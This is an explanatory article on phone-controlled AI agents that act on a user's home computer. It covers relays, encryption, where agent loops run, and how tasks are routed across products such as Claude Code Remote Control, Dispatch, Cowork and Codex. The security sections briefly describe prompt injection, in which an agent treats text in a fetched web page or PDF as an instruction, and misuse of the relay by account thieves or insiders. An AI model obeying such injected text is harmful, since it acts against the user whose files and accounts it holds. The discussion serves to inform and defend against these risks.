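# Controlling a home computer from a phone through an AI assistant: how tasks are routed and what is exposed

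## What phone control of a home computer is, and how it arrived

Phone control of a home computer through an AI assistant lets a person send a request from a phone and have an AI model carry it out on their own desktop or laptop, using the files, programs and signed-in accounts there. Several companies launched versions during 2026, first for programmers and within weeks for office workers.

Suppose a self-employed translator is on a train when her accountant writes to ask for this year's expenses. Her expenses spreadsheet is only on her laptop at home, and it doesn't yet include last week's train tickets. She opens an assistant's app on her phone and asks it to add the tickets and email the file to her accountant. A few minutes later the app shows her the finished email, with the spreadsheet attached, for approval, and she taps yes. Companies advertise the feature with similar errands. Google's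 *Gemini Spark updates*, which introduced the Mac version of its Gemini Spark agent, gives the example of a user away from home who asks for a sales report on the Mac. Spark finds the report, pulls out the total revenue and emails the number.

The phone only sends the request and shows the replies. The laptop is the host computer, the machine on which files open and actions take place. Both connect to a relay, a server that passes messages between them. The assistant company usually runs the relay, though with some products the user runs an equivalent, called a gateway.

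An agent does the work. It is an AI model that works through a task by calling tools. A tool is one operation that the model can request, such as reading a file or clicking a button. The model only produces text, so a separate program, called the agent loop, has to turn its requests into actions. The loop gets the next step from the model, runs it, returns the result and repeats. For the translator, it might repeat a dozen times to find the spreadsheet, open it, read the tickets, add the rows, save the file and draft the email. The loop can run on her laptop while the model runs on the company's servers, which often confuses people about what "local" means.

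Beforehand, she had paired her phone or account with the laptop, a one-time step that links the two. She had also made her Documents folder a connected folder, which the agent may read and write in, and authorised a connector, a link from the assistant to an online service, for her email. If the agent had found no other way to use the spreadsheet program, it could have resorted to computer use, the ability to see the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. The question she answered before the email went out was an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it.

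### Remote desktop and cloud agents

Remote desktop software has let people use a distant computer for decades. It sends a live picture of the screen to the person's device, and the person controls every step with taps and keystrokes. On a train, that would mean working on a full-size spreadsheet with a thumb and stopping whenever a tunnel cut the signal. With an agent, the phone needs a signal only long enough to send a one-sentence request and, later, to receive the answer or a question. The agent does the steps in between on the home computer. The phone shows a conversation, plus whatever evidence of progress the product sends. In *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), which announced phone access to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that evidence includes screenshots, test results, the text output of commands, and diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes to a file.

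Controlling the computer by phone is convenient, but the translator does not watch the agent open the file, so she relies on the model to pick the right spreadsheet and the right accountant. She also relies on it to resist prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction.

An agent can also work without the home computer. Liu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *nanoMuse*, traced how this became the common design in September 2026, when four companies released personal agents within a few weeks. Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's data centres, one per customer. Manus Cue and OpenAI's dots give each agent its own cloud computer. Liu and colleagues argue that such agents can reach anything that has a web page or an interface for other programs, but nothing else. The translator's spreadsheet has neither,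 so she would have had to upload it before she left, when she could have emailed it herself instead.

Liu and colleagues have a reason to overstate the gap, because they are building a rival that operates the user's own devices. Their own table of products lists Muse as able to operate a Mac's screen through a companion app. "Cloud" can describe where the agent loop runs or where its tools act, and many products combine remote and local operation. For example, Personal Computer, from the AI search company Perplexity, works with files on the user's Mac but does most of its processing on remote servers, according to Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users*.

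According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Gemini Spark can browse the web through Chrome on the user's computer, where it has access to every site the user is signed in to. If the computer shuts down before the task is finished, Spark may continue in a separate browser in the cloud. The cloud browser keeps working with the laptop closed, but when a site requires a sign-in, the task stops until the user takes over.

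### Reaching a computer behind a home router

Computers elsewhere on the internet normally cannot open a connection to a laptop at home, even though the laptop can open nearly any website. This is because of the router, the box that connects the household to the internet. The household usually has one public address, which belongs to the router. The laptop, television and phones have private addresses that work only within the home network. When a message arrives that no device in the house requested, the router has no record of which device should get it, so it drops the message. Many routers and computers also run a firewall, a filter designed to block uninvited traffic.

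When the laptop contacts a server from inside the house, however, the router records which device did so and lets the server's replies back through to it. This connection is called outbound because it starts inside the house, but data can flow in both directions for as long as it stays open.

People used to have two main ways to reach a home computer from outside. Port forwarding is a router rule that sends certain incoming traffic to one chosen device, which lets anyone on the internet try to connect to it. A VPN, or virtual private network, joins the phone and the home network over an encrypted link, which is safer but takes some skill to set up. With a relay, the user doesn't have to set up either one, because the phone and the laptop each make an outbound connection to the same server, which passes data between them.

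Anthropic gives the most detailed public account of such a design, in its documentation for a feature that lets a phone steer Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Remote Control*, as it stood in late November 2026, the program on the user's machine makes only outbound requests and never opens an inbound port. It registers with Anthropic's servers and then polls them, checking repeatedly for work. OpenAI describes the Codex relay in similar terms, as a layer that keeps machines reachable "without exposing them directly to the public internet". For the translator, this removes the danger of strangers connecting directly to her laptop, but it also makes her assistant account much more valuable to a thief.

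The messages are encrypted, but there are two kinds of encryption, which are easy to confuse. Encryption in transit protects one leg of the journey at a time, and its standard method is TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protection behind the padlock in a web browser). The phone encrypts the message for the relay, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the laptop. This stops someone spying on the train's wifi from reading the message, but the company that runs the relay can still read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's own devices can decrypt the message, so the relay forwards it without being able to read it.

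Remote Control uses TLS, and while it is connected, Anthropic stores the session transcript on its servers, including the user's messages, the model's replies and a record of tool activity. As long as the model runs on the company's computers, even end-to-end encryption between phone and laptop would not hide the data the model needs for a task. To add a row to a spreadsheet, for example, the model must first receive the spreadsheet's contents.

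### The launches of 2026

Most of the technology for controlling a home computer from a phone existed before the products did. According to Liu and colleagues, a program called Open Interpreter already let a model write and run code on the user's own computer in the first wave of agents after ChatGPT, and Anthropic's computer use later operated a desktop through screenshots. Two open-source projects, Hermes Agent (July 2025) and OpenClaw (November 2025), came closest to these products. Both run on the user's own computer or server and keep a memory between sessions, and users send them instructions through the chat apps already on their phones. Meanwhile, some programmers who used Claude Code had built their own ways to connect their phones to their computers, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic just released a mobile version of Claude Code* (2026) called brittle and prone to timing out.

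Anthropic replaced them with an official feature, Remote Control, on 24 February 2026. ASCII.jp (2026) reproduced the launch post by Noah Zweben, Claude Code's product manager, who offered the feature as a research preview to Max subscribers and suggested that they walk the dog while the session continued. *Claude Code Remote Control Keeps Your Agent Local* contrasted the launch with the approach of Cursor, a rival maker of coding tools, which had just given its agents computers in the cloud. Anthropic was betting that developers wanted the agent to stay on their own machines. Willison (2026) tried Remote Control a day after the announcement and, in *Claude Code Remote Control*, called it "a little bit janky". He had to sign out and in again to get past an error, and could run only one session at a time. By late November Anthropic offered Remote Control on every plan from Pro upwards and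 had added a mode that serves several sessions at once.

Dispatch followed in March and extended the idea beyond programming. It is part of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and lets a person message Cowork on the desktop from the Claude phone app. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Remote control your computer with Dispatch*, one message from the phone prompts Claude to read a spreadsheet of competitors on the computer, search the web for news about each, and save a report to Google Drive. The computer has to stay awake with the Claude app open throughout. Dispatch still required a Max plan, which Gioino priced at $200 a month, when Gioino (2026) reviewed it for Fortune on 28 April in *I used Claude's new Dispatch feature for a month*.

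Perplexity's Personal Computer reached the Mac in the spring. It too began on a $200 plan. About a month later, Engadget reported that the company had opened it to all Mac users and that its features included control from an iPhone.

On 14 May, OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT app for iPhone and Android, in preview, on all plans including the free one. At first the phone could connect only to the Codex app on a Mac, with Windows support to come later. Users pair the two by scanning a QR code on the Mac's screen with the phone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App*. OpenAI warned users to pair only devices they own and trust.

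On 30 June, OpenClaw gained phone apps that pair with a gateway the user hosts (Priyadarshini, 2026, *OpenClaw lands on Android and iOS*). Google brought Gemini Spark to its Mac app the same day, but without phone control. *Gemini Spark can now automate your most repetitive desktop tasks* (Sood, 2026) reported the next morning that phone control was coming soon, and Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists its release under 14 July. Spark was then available to subscribers on Google's top plan in most countries, but not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Nigeria or the European Economic Area.

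In July, Cowork also became available on phones and in web browsers in its own right. Until then it had run on the user's laptop and stopped when the laptop did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, it could now keep working with the lid closed and run scheduled tasks with none of the user's devices online. It still needed the desktop app to reach local files and the user's own browser, so with the translator's laptop shut, Cowork could have written to her accountant but could not have opened the spreadsheet.

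Cursor had put its agents in the cloud before Remote Control came out. In October, it introduced remote control of agents on the user's own computer. LM Studio, whose software runs AI models on a person's own hardware, added Agent Remote Control in November.

### Who wants it, and for what

The translator is away from home and wants something that is there. Gioino used Dispatch for a month, mostly for similar errands: finding a lost file, preparing for a meeting when lunch ran over, pulling one number out of a spreadsheet, and compiling receipts for an expense report. Gioino called these "annoying, ordinary things", and they are more modest than what companies promise agents will do.

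OpenAI stresses a different need. Agents now work for long stretches and stall when they reach a decision only the user can make. In one of OpenAI's examples, a programmer starts Codex on a large rewrite before leaving for the office. Halfway through the commute, Codex finds two workable approaches, and the programmer picks one from the phone instead of leaving the job idle until they reach a desk. This seems the stronger of the two reasons for people who already use agents every day, and it matters more as they hand over longer jobs.

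It is hard to say how many people do either. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that more than 4 million people used Codex each week, but that number covers all use of Codex, most of which may well have happened at a desk. Anthropic found that more than 90% of Cowork use was something other than software development, and that business operations and content creation together made up roughly half. This is decent evidence that demand for agents reaches well past programmers, but it doesn't measure phone use, because Anthropic collected the data while Cowork still ran on the laptop and did not break out tasks that came in through Dispatch. VentureBeat reported annualized revenue of $2.5 billion for Claude Code as of February, but that figure doesn't isolate phone use either. Competitors copied one another quickly, which shows that they expect demand, but this is weaker evidence than a count of users.

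A better sign may be that some people set aside a whole computer for the purpose. Perplexity suggests running its Personal Computer product around the clock on a Mac mini, a small desktop machine, and Engadget noted that some OpenClaw users were already using Mac minis this way. A dedicated machine avoids the most common practical obstacle, which is that a laptop cannot receive instructions while it is asleep.

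Gioino ran into that obstacle and a few others. Dispatch had trouble sending a screenshot anywhere outside the Claude app, and sometimes Gioino could have found the file in seconds by looking in the downloads folder. Gioino also found it unnerving to leave a laptop at the office, always on and unlocked. Because of the risk, the IT department insisted that the trial take place on a tester laptop.

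## How a message from the phone becomes an action on the computer

The route a message takes depends mostly on where the agent loop runs. In some products, it runs on the laptop at home, and the phone works as a second screen. In others, it runs on the company's servers and accesses the laptop when it needs a file. A smaller group of programs lets the user run the server that connects the phone and the laptop.

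To follow the translator's request through each arrangement, suppose her train tickets are PDFs in the same Documents folder as the expenses spreadsheet.

### The loop on the laptop

With Claude Code's Remote Control, the translator has to start at her laptop, because nothing can reach it until a program there contacts Anthropic's servers. Before leaving home, she starts Claude Code in her Documents folder in server mode, which keeps the program running while it waits for a phone or browser to connect. The program registers with Anthropic's servers and starts polling them for work. At this point the files and the running program are on the laptop, and the servers have little more than a record that the session exists.

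On the train, she types her request into the Claude app, and the phone sends it to Anthropic. The phone doesn't have or need the laptop's address, because Anthropic's server matches the message to her session and passes it to the laptop over what Anthropic calls a streaming connection, which stays open so that new text can arrive immediately. The server also adds the message to the stored transcript, which keeps her devices in sync and lets the session resume after a dropped connection.

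The loop on the laptop adds her message to the conversation and sends it to the model, which also runs on Anthropic's servers, so the request goes straight back to Anthropic. Those servers only relayed the message to the laptop, but now they run the model, as they would if she were typing at the laptop. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps to list the contents of the folder. The laptop runs it and returns the list, the model picks out the expenses file, and the exchange repeats until the loop has read the tickets and written the new rows to the laptop's disk. The spreadsheet stays on the laptop, but everything the model read from it has passed through Anthropic's servers. The reply then travels back through the relay to her phone.

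If one of the tickets was on paper, she could photograph it, and the model would receive the photo as part of her message. Claude Code downloads any other kind of file to the laptop and gives the model a reference to it. If a download fails, her message still arrives, with a note that an attachment is missing.

The user cannot run a command on the laptop directly from the phone. In the laptop's terminal, the window for typed commands, a line that starts with an exclamation mark can run as a command. If the user sends the same line from the phone, Claude Code passes it to the model as an ordinary message. This offers some protection against a mistyped command, but much less against someone with bad intentions, who can ask the model to run the command.

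OpenAI divides the work in a similar way for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, as of May 2026, the phone sends prompts, approvals and follow-up messages, while the connected computer provides the files, the command line, the plugins and any websites where the user is signed in. OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that the loop runs on that computer. One sign that it does is that remote access stops as soon as the user closes Codex there, whereas a loop in the cloud could have continued with other parts of the task.

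Codex can also work on a project stored on a remote server. The phone still connects only to the Mac, which runs the commands on the server over SSH, the standard encrypted way to control a distant machine. By 5 November the phone could also pair with a Windows machine, according to Product Compass' *Cursor Remote Control*, a guide to phone control of coding agents.

Copilot, another coding agent, follows the same pattern. GitHub's *Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available* (2026) describes a session that starts on the user's computer and streams its activity live to GitHub's phone app and website. The user can redirect the agent mid-task from either one, or queue a message for it to handle when the current step ends.

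### The loop in the company's cloud

Cowork also used to run its loop on the user's computer. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved all new Cowork tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans to its own servers. The phone's part in the task looks the same as before, but nearly everything else now happens in a different place.

When the translator opens a Cowork session, Anthropic creates a sandbox, an isolated environment where the loop and any code run. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session's sandbox shares nothing with the others and disappears when the session ends. At the start, the sandbox contains her request but none of her files.

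The sandbox has no direct route to the laptop, so when the model requests the expenses file, the request goes to the Claude Desktop app on the laptop over a connection that Anthropic brokers. The app acts only if the file is in a folder she has connected and the tool call passes a check against her permissions, which is repeated for every local call. The app then sends a copy of only that file to the sandbox, where code adds the rows, and writes the result back to her Documents folder.

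Anthropic's servers handle the email without involving the laptop. They call her email connector, and the token that authorises the call (a string of characters that works like a password) never enters the sandbox. Malicious code that got into the sandbox therefore couldn't steal the token, though it might still get the agent to misuse the connector. The sandbox also can't open connections to private network addresses, so it can't reach the other devices in her house. Anything it sends to the internet has to go through a proxy, a server that lets traffic out only to approved destinations and that the sandbox can't reconfigure.

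This may not work for someone who thinks of the task on the train. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, a cloud session can read and write files on the computer only if the user started it on the desktop or it is a scheduled task. If the translator started the session on her phone, it could not open the spreadsheet, even with the laptop awake and the app open. She would have had to start it on the desktop before leaving and continue it from the phone. The architecture overview doesn't mention this restriction and lists only a connected folder and an online app as requirements. The restriction probably applies, since a general overview could easily leave it out, but it would be safer for her to test this before relying on the feature.

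Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic explained the October change in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*. In the older version, the model already ran in the cloud, but Anthropic shipped a virtual machine to the user's computer to run the agent's code safely. Users disliked losing disk space, battery life and speed to the virtual machine, and having work stop when they closed the laptop. The agent loop ran directly on the computer, outside the virtual machine, and handled files in the connected folders. So the October change moved the loop and the virtual machine, but not the model.

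On the laptop, the agent could write a short program to add up ten years of invoices, and the model might see only the total. In the cloud, a copy of the whole file has to be uploaded before any program can work on it. This difference matters more for a large client database than for the translator's small spreadsheet, most of which the model would probably have read either way. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* adds that very large files, or very many of them, may be slower.

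Individual subscribers cannot opt out of running Cowork tasks in the cloud. Anthropic removed the setting that kept tasks on the computer, and points people who want local work to Claude Code in the desktop app. Tasks already started on the computer stay there until they finish. *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* still describes a switch between cloud and local sessions, but for individual plans the dated notice of the October change overrides it. The cloud is also the default for companies on the Team and Enterprise plans, but their existing desktop installations can keep running tasks locally.

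### Dispatch after the October change

Dispatch seems to be an exception. Pluto Security, a company that reverse-engineered the desktop app under the earlier design, used the app's log files to trace a message from end to end. The phone sends the message to Anthropic's servers, which push it to a part of the desktop app called the sessions bridge as soon as it comes in. The bridge passes it to a parent agent that is always present on the Mac, and the parent starts a child agent to do the task. The parent checks the child's transcript from time to time while it works, then sends the result back to the phone through Anthropic's servers.

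Anthropic revised its help article on Dispatch, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, after the October change. The new version still says that "Dispatch runs your tasks on your desktop" and contrasts this with a cloud session. Anthropic's documentation for the desktop app likewise says that the computer registers itself as a "Dispatch host" whenever Claude Desktop is running. Neither page mentions the agent loop by name.

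Read literally, the architecture overview implies that new Cowork sessions opened by Dispatch for office work should run in the cloud. It limits local sessions on the Pro and Max plans to tasks that people started on the device before 6 October, with no exception for Dispatch. But the pages specifically about Dispatch deserve more weight, and they require the computer to stay awake while Claude works, which would be strange if the loop had moved to the cloud. Dispatch therefore most likely still runs its loop on the host computer. A new trace like Pluto's would show where the loop runs.

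This will soon matter to few people, because Anthropic now describes Dispatch as a limited beta, closed to new users, and lets existing users keep it "for now". If the translator signed up today, she could instead start the session in Cowork on her laptop before leaving, or leave Claude Code running there with Remote Control.

### Where Cursor's loop runs

Cursor's own pages conflict about where its loop runs. Before releasing its remote control in October, Cursor offered a beta during the summer. In the forum thread */remote-control command missing on latest Cursor*, a user named serg had expected it to be "merely a proxy to my local agent", but kevinn of Cursor explained that Cursor created a representation of the session in its cloud, and the phone connected to that. Each tool call then went to a worker, a small program on the Mac that ran the call on the local files. This is close to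 Cowork's present design, except that commands and tests ran on the user's machine instead of in a sandbox.

In the documentation for its iPhone app, Cursor still describes that arrangement. The user types a command to hand a session over, and the loop moves to Cursor's cloud while the tools stay on the computer. In the changelog entry for the October version, however, Cursor says remote control "doesn't move your agents anywhere". The agent keeps running on the computer, and the app connects to it. The user's computers appear in the app automatically, and the feature doesn't need Cursor's cloud agents.

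Product Compass, which dates the changelog entry to 6 October, noticed the conflict and treated the changelog as a shorter version of what the documentation describes. Its author sells a competing product that promises to keep the whole agent on the user's machine, and benefits if readers believe that Cursor's doesn't. The reading is still reasonable, because kevinn had also said of the summer version that the real work happened on the user's computer. Even so, the changelog is more likely to be right about the October version. The documentation describes a manual handover that the new version no longer seems to need, so its account of the loop may be out of date too. It is also hard to see how the loop could move to the cloud without moving the agent anywhere. Cursor's October version probably belongs with Claude Code and Codex, but Cursor should correct one of the two pages.

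### A gateway the user runs

OpenClaw users run their own gateway instead of using Anthropic's or OpenAI's relay. If the translator used OpenClaw, her phone would pair with a gateway on her laptop, and the gateway would pass her message to the loop on the same machine. No assistant company would relay messages between her phone and laptop, but if the loop used a company's model, that company would still receive the rows of her spreadsheet.

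Running the gateway at home also brings back the router problem. The phone can easily reach the laptop on her own wifi, but on the train it needs another path, such as a VPN or a mesh network (software that joins a person's devices in a private encrypted network wherever they are). OpenAI recommends either one for reaching a Codex machine on another network, and warns against exposing the Codex server directly to the internet.

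Sending OpenClaw instructions through a chat app also solves the router problem, because the chat company's servers relay them, but it again puts a company between the phone and the computer.

Other projects make different compromises. *agy-remote*, a small community program, connects Google's Antigravity coding agent to a web app on the phone. The user hosts it, and it uses no cloud relay. AFK Pilot, which the Product Compass guide's author sells, keeps the agents on the user's computer but passes messages through its own relay. The guide's author says this relay handles messages in memory and never stores them, which may well be true but is hard for users to check.

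End-to-end encryption would make such a check less important, although the relay's operator could still see which devices were communicating and how much data they sent. If the translator also ran the model on her own hardware, with software such as LM Studio, her accounts could stay on her devices until the email went out. She would need a computer powerful enough to run a capable model and would have to leave it on.

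### When the laptop sleeps or the connection drops

Losing the phone's signal does little harm in any of these designs until the agent needs an answer from the user. Dispatch waits ten minutes for an answer, then refuses the request on the user's behalf and continues without that action. If the translator lost signal in a long tunnel, Dispatch could finish the spreadsheet but not send the email.

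It is more serious when the laptop drops out, and here the products differ.

| Product | The laptop sleeps | The program closes | The laptop loses its network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Remote Control (late November 2026) | Reconnects when the laptop is back online | Session goes offline until the user brings it back | Server mode gives up after about ten minutes; an interactive session keeps retrying |
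| Codex (May 2026) | Remote access stops until the Mac wakes | Remote access stops until Codex is open again | Remote access stops until the network returns |
| Cowork in the cloud (since 6 October 2026) | Session continues without local files | Session continues without local files | Session continues without local files |

In May, Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* said the ten-minute limit applied to every session. By late November, it applied only to server mode. Interactive sessions, in which a person can also type at the laptop, kept trying to reconnect for as long as the outage lasted.

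That is an improvement, but the limit now affects server mode, which is built for people who are away and so least able to deal with it. If the translator's home broadband fails for 15 minutes while she is on the train, the program on her laptop exits. She cannot restart it from the Claude app, so someone has to run the command again on the laptop. The limit counts only time when the laptop is awake but cannot reach the network, so a laptop that slept all afternoon could still reconnect by itself. For a long absence, an interactive session with Remote Control switched on looks safer.

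Stopping the program on purpose does less damage. If the user stops server mode from the keyboard, running it again in the same folder within about four hours normally brings the old sessions back. If one session crashes while the server is still running, a message from the phone can revive it.

Cowork's cloud sessions are harder to interrupt than the older kind, but they can leave a task half done. If the laptop falls asleep after the agent has fetched the spreadsheet but before it has saved the new version, the agent could still finish the rows in the sandbox's copy and even send the email. The file in her Documents folder would stay as it was, leaving her with two versions of her accounts. This is less of a risk with the older kind of session because the whole task may stop. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* warns that a task that began on the computer before 6 October may have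 ended if the app closed or the computer went to sleep.

Most of these failures are avoidable if the laptop stays awake, and several products have a setting for this, but it works only under certain conditions. Cursor requires the computer to be plugged in with the lid open. OpenAI's instructions for Mac laptops are similar, but allow a closed lid if the user also connects an external display. If a person shuts the laptop and puts it in a drawer before leaving, as many would, no design that depends on the laptop will work.

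It can be hard to tell from the phone whether Claude is still working. When Remote Control shows that it can't reach the computer, Claude may have stopped, or it may still be changing files. Pluto Security had a similar problem with Dispatch when the phone seemed stuck several times while the agent was working on the desktop. If the user resends the request at that point, the agent might enter the same tickets twice.

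### What closed ports protect against

Automated programs constantly scan the internet for machines that accept connections, then look for weaknesses in those that answer. Remote Control opens no ports on the laptop for these programs to find. This also helps protect the laptop from other passengers on the train's wifi, where there is no home router to block incoming connections.

At home, the router already blocks most unsolicited connections from the internet, so the main benefit is that the user doesn't have to weaken that defence with port forwarding.

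Closed ports don't stop someone who can send messages through the relay. A thief who has taken over the translator's account, or picked up her unlocked phone, can send instructions down the same connection she uses. The router and firewall let them through because the laptop opened that connection itself. They also let through instructions from someone inside the relay company or an intruder in its systems. In all these cases, her safety depends on what the relay checks before it passes a message on. Cursor, for example, ties each session to one account and one machine, and rejects requests for agents that the sender doesn't own. Anthropic offers an optional rule that only devices the user has enrolled may connect. A prompt injection doesn't need an open port or access to the relay, because the agent itself fetches the web page or opens the PDF that contains it.

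It may also be hard to work out afterwards who sent an instruction. Pluto Security found that Dispatch's logs on the Mac recorded nothing about the device a message came from, and concluded that the system cannot identify who sent a command. The evidence does not establish that conclusion, because Anthropic's servers may keep a record that the Mac does not. But if the translator came home to find a folder missing, she could find the instruction that led to it in her laptop's logs but not whether it came from her phone.

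## Choosing which computer does the work

Suppose the translator now has a second computer, a Mac mini that stays on at home, and has moved her accounts to it. She now takes her laptop to the agency where she works three days a week. Its browser is signed in to her agency email, and its Documents folder still has a copy of the expenses spreadsheet from March. She uses the same assistant account on both computers. On the train, with the laptop asleep in her bag, she again asks the agent to add last week's tickets to the spreadsheet and email it to her accountant.

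Routing a task involves three choices: whether the agent works in the company's cloud or on one of the user's computers, which computer it uses, and which program on that computer does the work. Products often blur the distinction between these choices. A fixed rule usually determines whether the agent works in the cloud or at home, and the user usually picks the computer. The model has the most influence over which program is used.

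### Cloud or home computer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, its agent for long office tasks such as working on documents and spreadsheets, in July 2026. Where it ran depended on which app the user opened. On phones and the web it ran in the cloud, while in the desktop app it could also use local files and programs. Cloud conversations did not appear in the desktop app, and desktop conversations stayed on the computer.

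This confused even people who follow such products closely. On 10 July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and described it as OpenAI "trying (unsuccessfully) to clarify ChatGPT Work". The next day, Gruber (2026), of the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted a longer version, in which OpenAI added that Codex was a mode in the desktop app. Users could not select it on a phone, but they could still reach some desktop Codex tasks from there. In August, Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* found that the desktop app had cloud and local modes, and that users could not move a local task to the cloud.

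OpenAI has since fixed part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, cloud conversations sync across phone, web and desktop as of 1 December 2026. But Work on a phone still runs in the cloud and can't open files on the user's computer, so a request the translator typed there would reach neither the Mac mini nor the laptop.

To use one of her own computers, she has to open the Remote tab in the same phone app. In August, OpenAI's *Working on your phone* described Remote as a way to start tasks on a connected computer, using its files, desktop apps and browser. The December help page mentions only "supported desktop Codex chats". Because that page is newer, she should expect to work with Codex, a tool that OpenAI built for programmers. Codex can work in local folders and could probably update a spreadsheet, but few people with an expenses file would think to look there.

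A programmer can send the same coding request from the same phone app to either the home computer or Codex Cloud, which runs it on OpenAI's computers. To use Codex Cloud, the user first has to set up an environment on the desktop or the web.

Claude Code has a similar overlap. Its cloud version and Remote Control share a website and phone app, so a person may see both kinds of session there. As of May 2026, Anthropic marked Remote Control sessions with a computer icon, plus a green dot when the computer was online. The icon matters because only Remote Control sessions can open files on the home computer.

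Some agents start in the cloud regardless of what the user does. OpenAI's dots, for example, work on cloud computers, where they can use over 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Grok Bot, an agent from xAI, also works on a cloud computer by default and needs separate permission to access the user's own machines. Gemini Spark can move from the user's own browser to one in the cloud partway through a task.

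On a company account, the employer may make the choice. Administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can allow local Work and block cloud Work. Staff can then use the desktop app but cannot start cloud tasks from their phones.

### Which home computer

A primary machine is the host computer that receives tasks from the phone unless the user names another. The user sets it once, like a default printer. That would suit the translator, who nearly always wants tasks to run on the Mac mini.

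However, the instructions for Codex, Remote Control, Dispatch, Cowork and Grok Bot describe no setting that does this. Each product chooses a computer in some other way, and a few happen to end up with something close to a primary machine.

In Codex, the user chooses which computer does the work. She pairs each computer once, then switches between connected hosts from the phone. The hosts can include both Macs and Windows PCs, since an update that 9to5Mac covered in late May added support for Windows hosts. In its May instructions, OpenAI didn't explain which host the phone shows first or describe an automatic switch when the selected host is asleep. It suggested switching manually if the laptop is unavailable, by starting a conversation on an always-on computer from the phone and continuing it later from the laptop. The laptop then acts as a second remote control, and the files stay on the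 always-on computer.

With Remote Control, the translator picks the computer before she leaves home, by starting a session on it. On her phone, she chooses from a list of sessions, each belonging to one computer and one folder. If she names a session herself, the name doesn't change. Otherwise, its title begins with the computer's network name, as in Anthropic's example "myhost-graceful-unicorn", until she sends a message, and then it changes to reflect what she wrote. An unnamed session that carries over an earlier conversation takes its title from the last meaningful message instead. After a week, she could have two unnamed sessions about train tickets and no way to tell from the titles which one is on the Mac mini.

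Dispatch comes closest to having a primary machine, though the user doesn't exactly choose it. In the spring 2026 Mac Power Users forum thread *How do run Claude Code & Cowork on my MacStudio*, one user had Dispatch running on a Mac Studio and tried to open it on a MacBook. The user got a message saying that an agent was already running on the Mac Studio, and that to take over, they should quit the Claude app there and restart it on the MacBook. Another user, who had two laptops, had never seen the message. A third had run into the same limit and believed that only phones and tablets could join a Dispatch conversation already running on another computer.

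This limited evidence suggests that Dispatch stays on the first computer to run it until someone quits the app there, though Anthropic may have changed this since. If the translator's laptop ran Dispatch first, her request would wait for the laptop, which is asleep in her bag. If the Mac mini ran it first, her request would go to the computer she wants, but she could not move Dispatch to the laptop without going home to quit the app or finding another way to control the Mac mini.

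A Cowork cloud session can open the Mac mini's connected folders if she started it there and the desktop app is open, but not if she started it on the phone. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026, a Cowork session on the phone can still use the browser built into the desktop app whenever that app is online. The help page doesn't cover what happens if the app is open on two computers. It also doesn't cover this for scheduled tasks, where the question arises because they can reach local folders but don't have to start on a desktop.

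Grok Bot has a separate setting for whether the agent may run commands on each computer. According to xAI's *Settings and notifications*, last updated on 13 November 2026, the user can see every desktop where she has signed in and rename them. In October, xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* listed the options as always, never and ask every time, which was the default. If the translator set the laptop to never, the Mac mini would be the only computer left. Neither guide explains how the agent would choose between them if she allowed both.

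Another Grok Bot setting sends the cloud computer's web traffic through one of the user's desktops, so that the traffic reaches websites from her home internet address. Only one desktop can do this at a time, and she switches to another by sending a message from it. The setting is easy to mistake for a primary machine, but it does not affect where commands run. Companies can make it compulsory, in which case the agent will not open the affected sites when none of the user's computers is connected, even though the cloud computer has its own connection.

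A few products let the user name a computer in the request. Zo, an assistant, can run commands on any computer where the user has installed its desktop app, and Zo Computer's *Devices* recommends referring to the device by name. The translator would write "on the Mac mini" and rely on the model to follow that instruction. In nanoMuse, the open-source agent that Liu and colleagues are building, the agent on each device can call on the others, so one request can involve a phone and a Mac. The user must first grant permission on the device that would act, either once or permanently. If the translator were on a train, she could use the Mac mini only if she had already granted permission there.

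The table shows where the translator's request would go under each of the main products' rules.

| Product and date of its rule | What decides | Where the request goes | If the Mac mini is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work on the phone (December 2026) | Fixed rule | The cloud, without files from either computer | No effect |
| Codex through Remote (May 2026) | The user | The computer she selects | She can select the laptop if it is awake |
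| Claude Code Remote Control (May 2026) | The user | The computer where she started the session | She needs a session that is already running on the laptop |
| Dispatch (spring and August 2026) | The computer already running it, according to users | The Mac mini, if Dispatch is running there | The task cannot run |
| Cowork, started on the phone (November 2026) | Fixed rule | The cloud, without files from either computer | The session continues, but can't use that computer's browser |
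| Cowork, started on the Mac mini (November 2026) | Where she started it | The cloud, with the Mac mini's connected folders | The session continues without the files |
| Grok Bot (October and November 2026) | Her permissions; xAI's guides give no rule beyond that | The agent's cloud computer, or one she has allowed | xAI's guides give no rule |

### Which program on that computer

Even on the right computer, the task can go to more than one program. As Anthropic described Dispatch in August 2026, the user has one continuous conversation and can't start a second. Claude decides what kind of work each task is and opens a Claude Code session for software development or a Cowork session for other office work. The translator's request should go to Cowork, but if she phrased it as "write a script that adds up my tickets", it might well go to Claude Code, although she wants the same result.

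She may not notice, because Dispatch sends back the outcome and leaves out most of the steps. She can check the work later at the Mac mini, where each session appears in the sidebar of the program that ran it.

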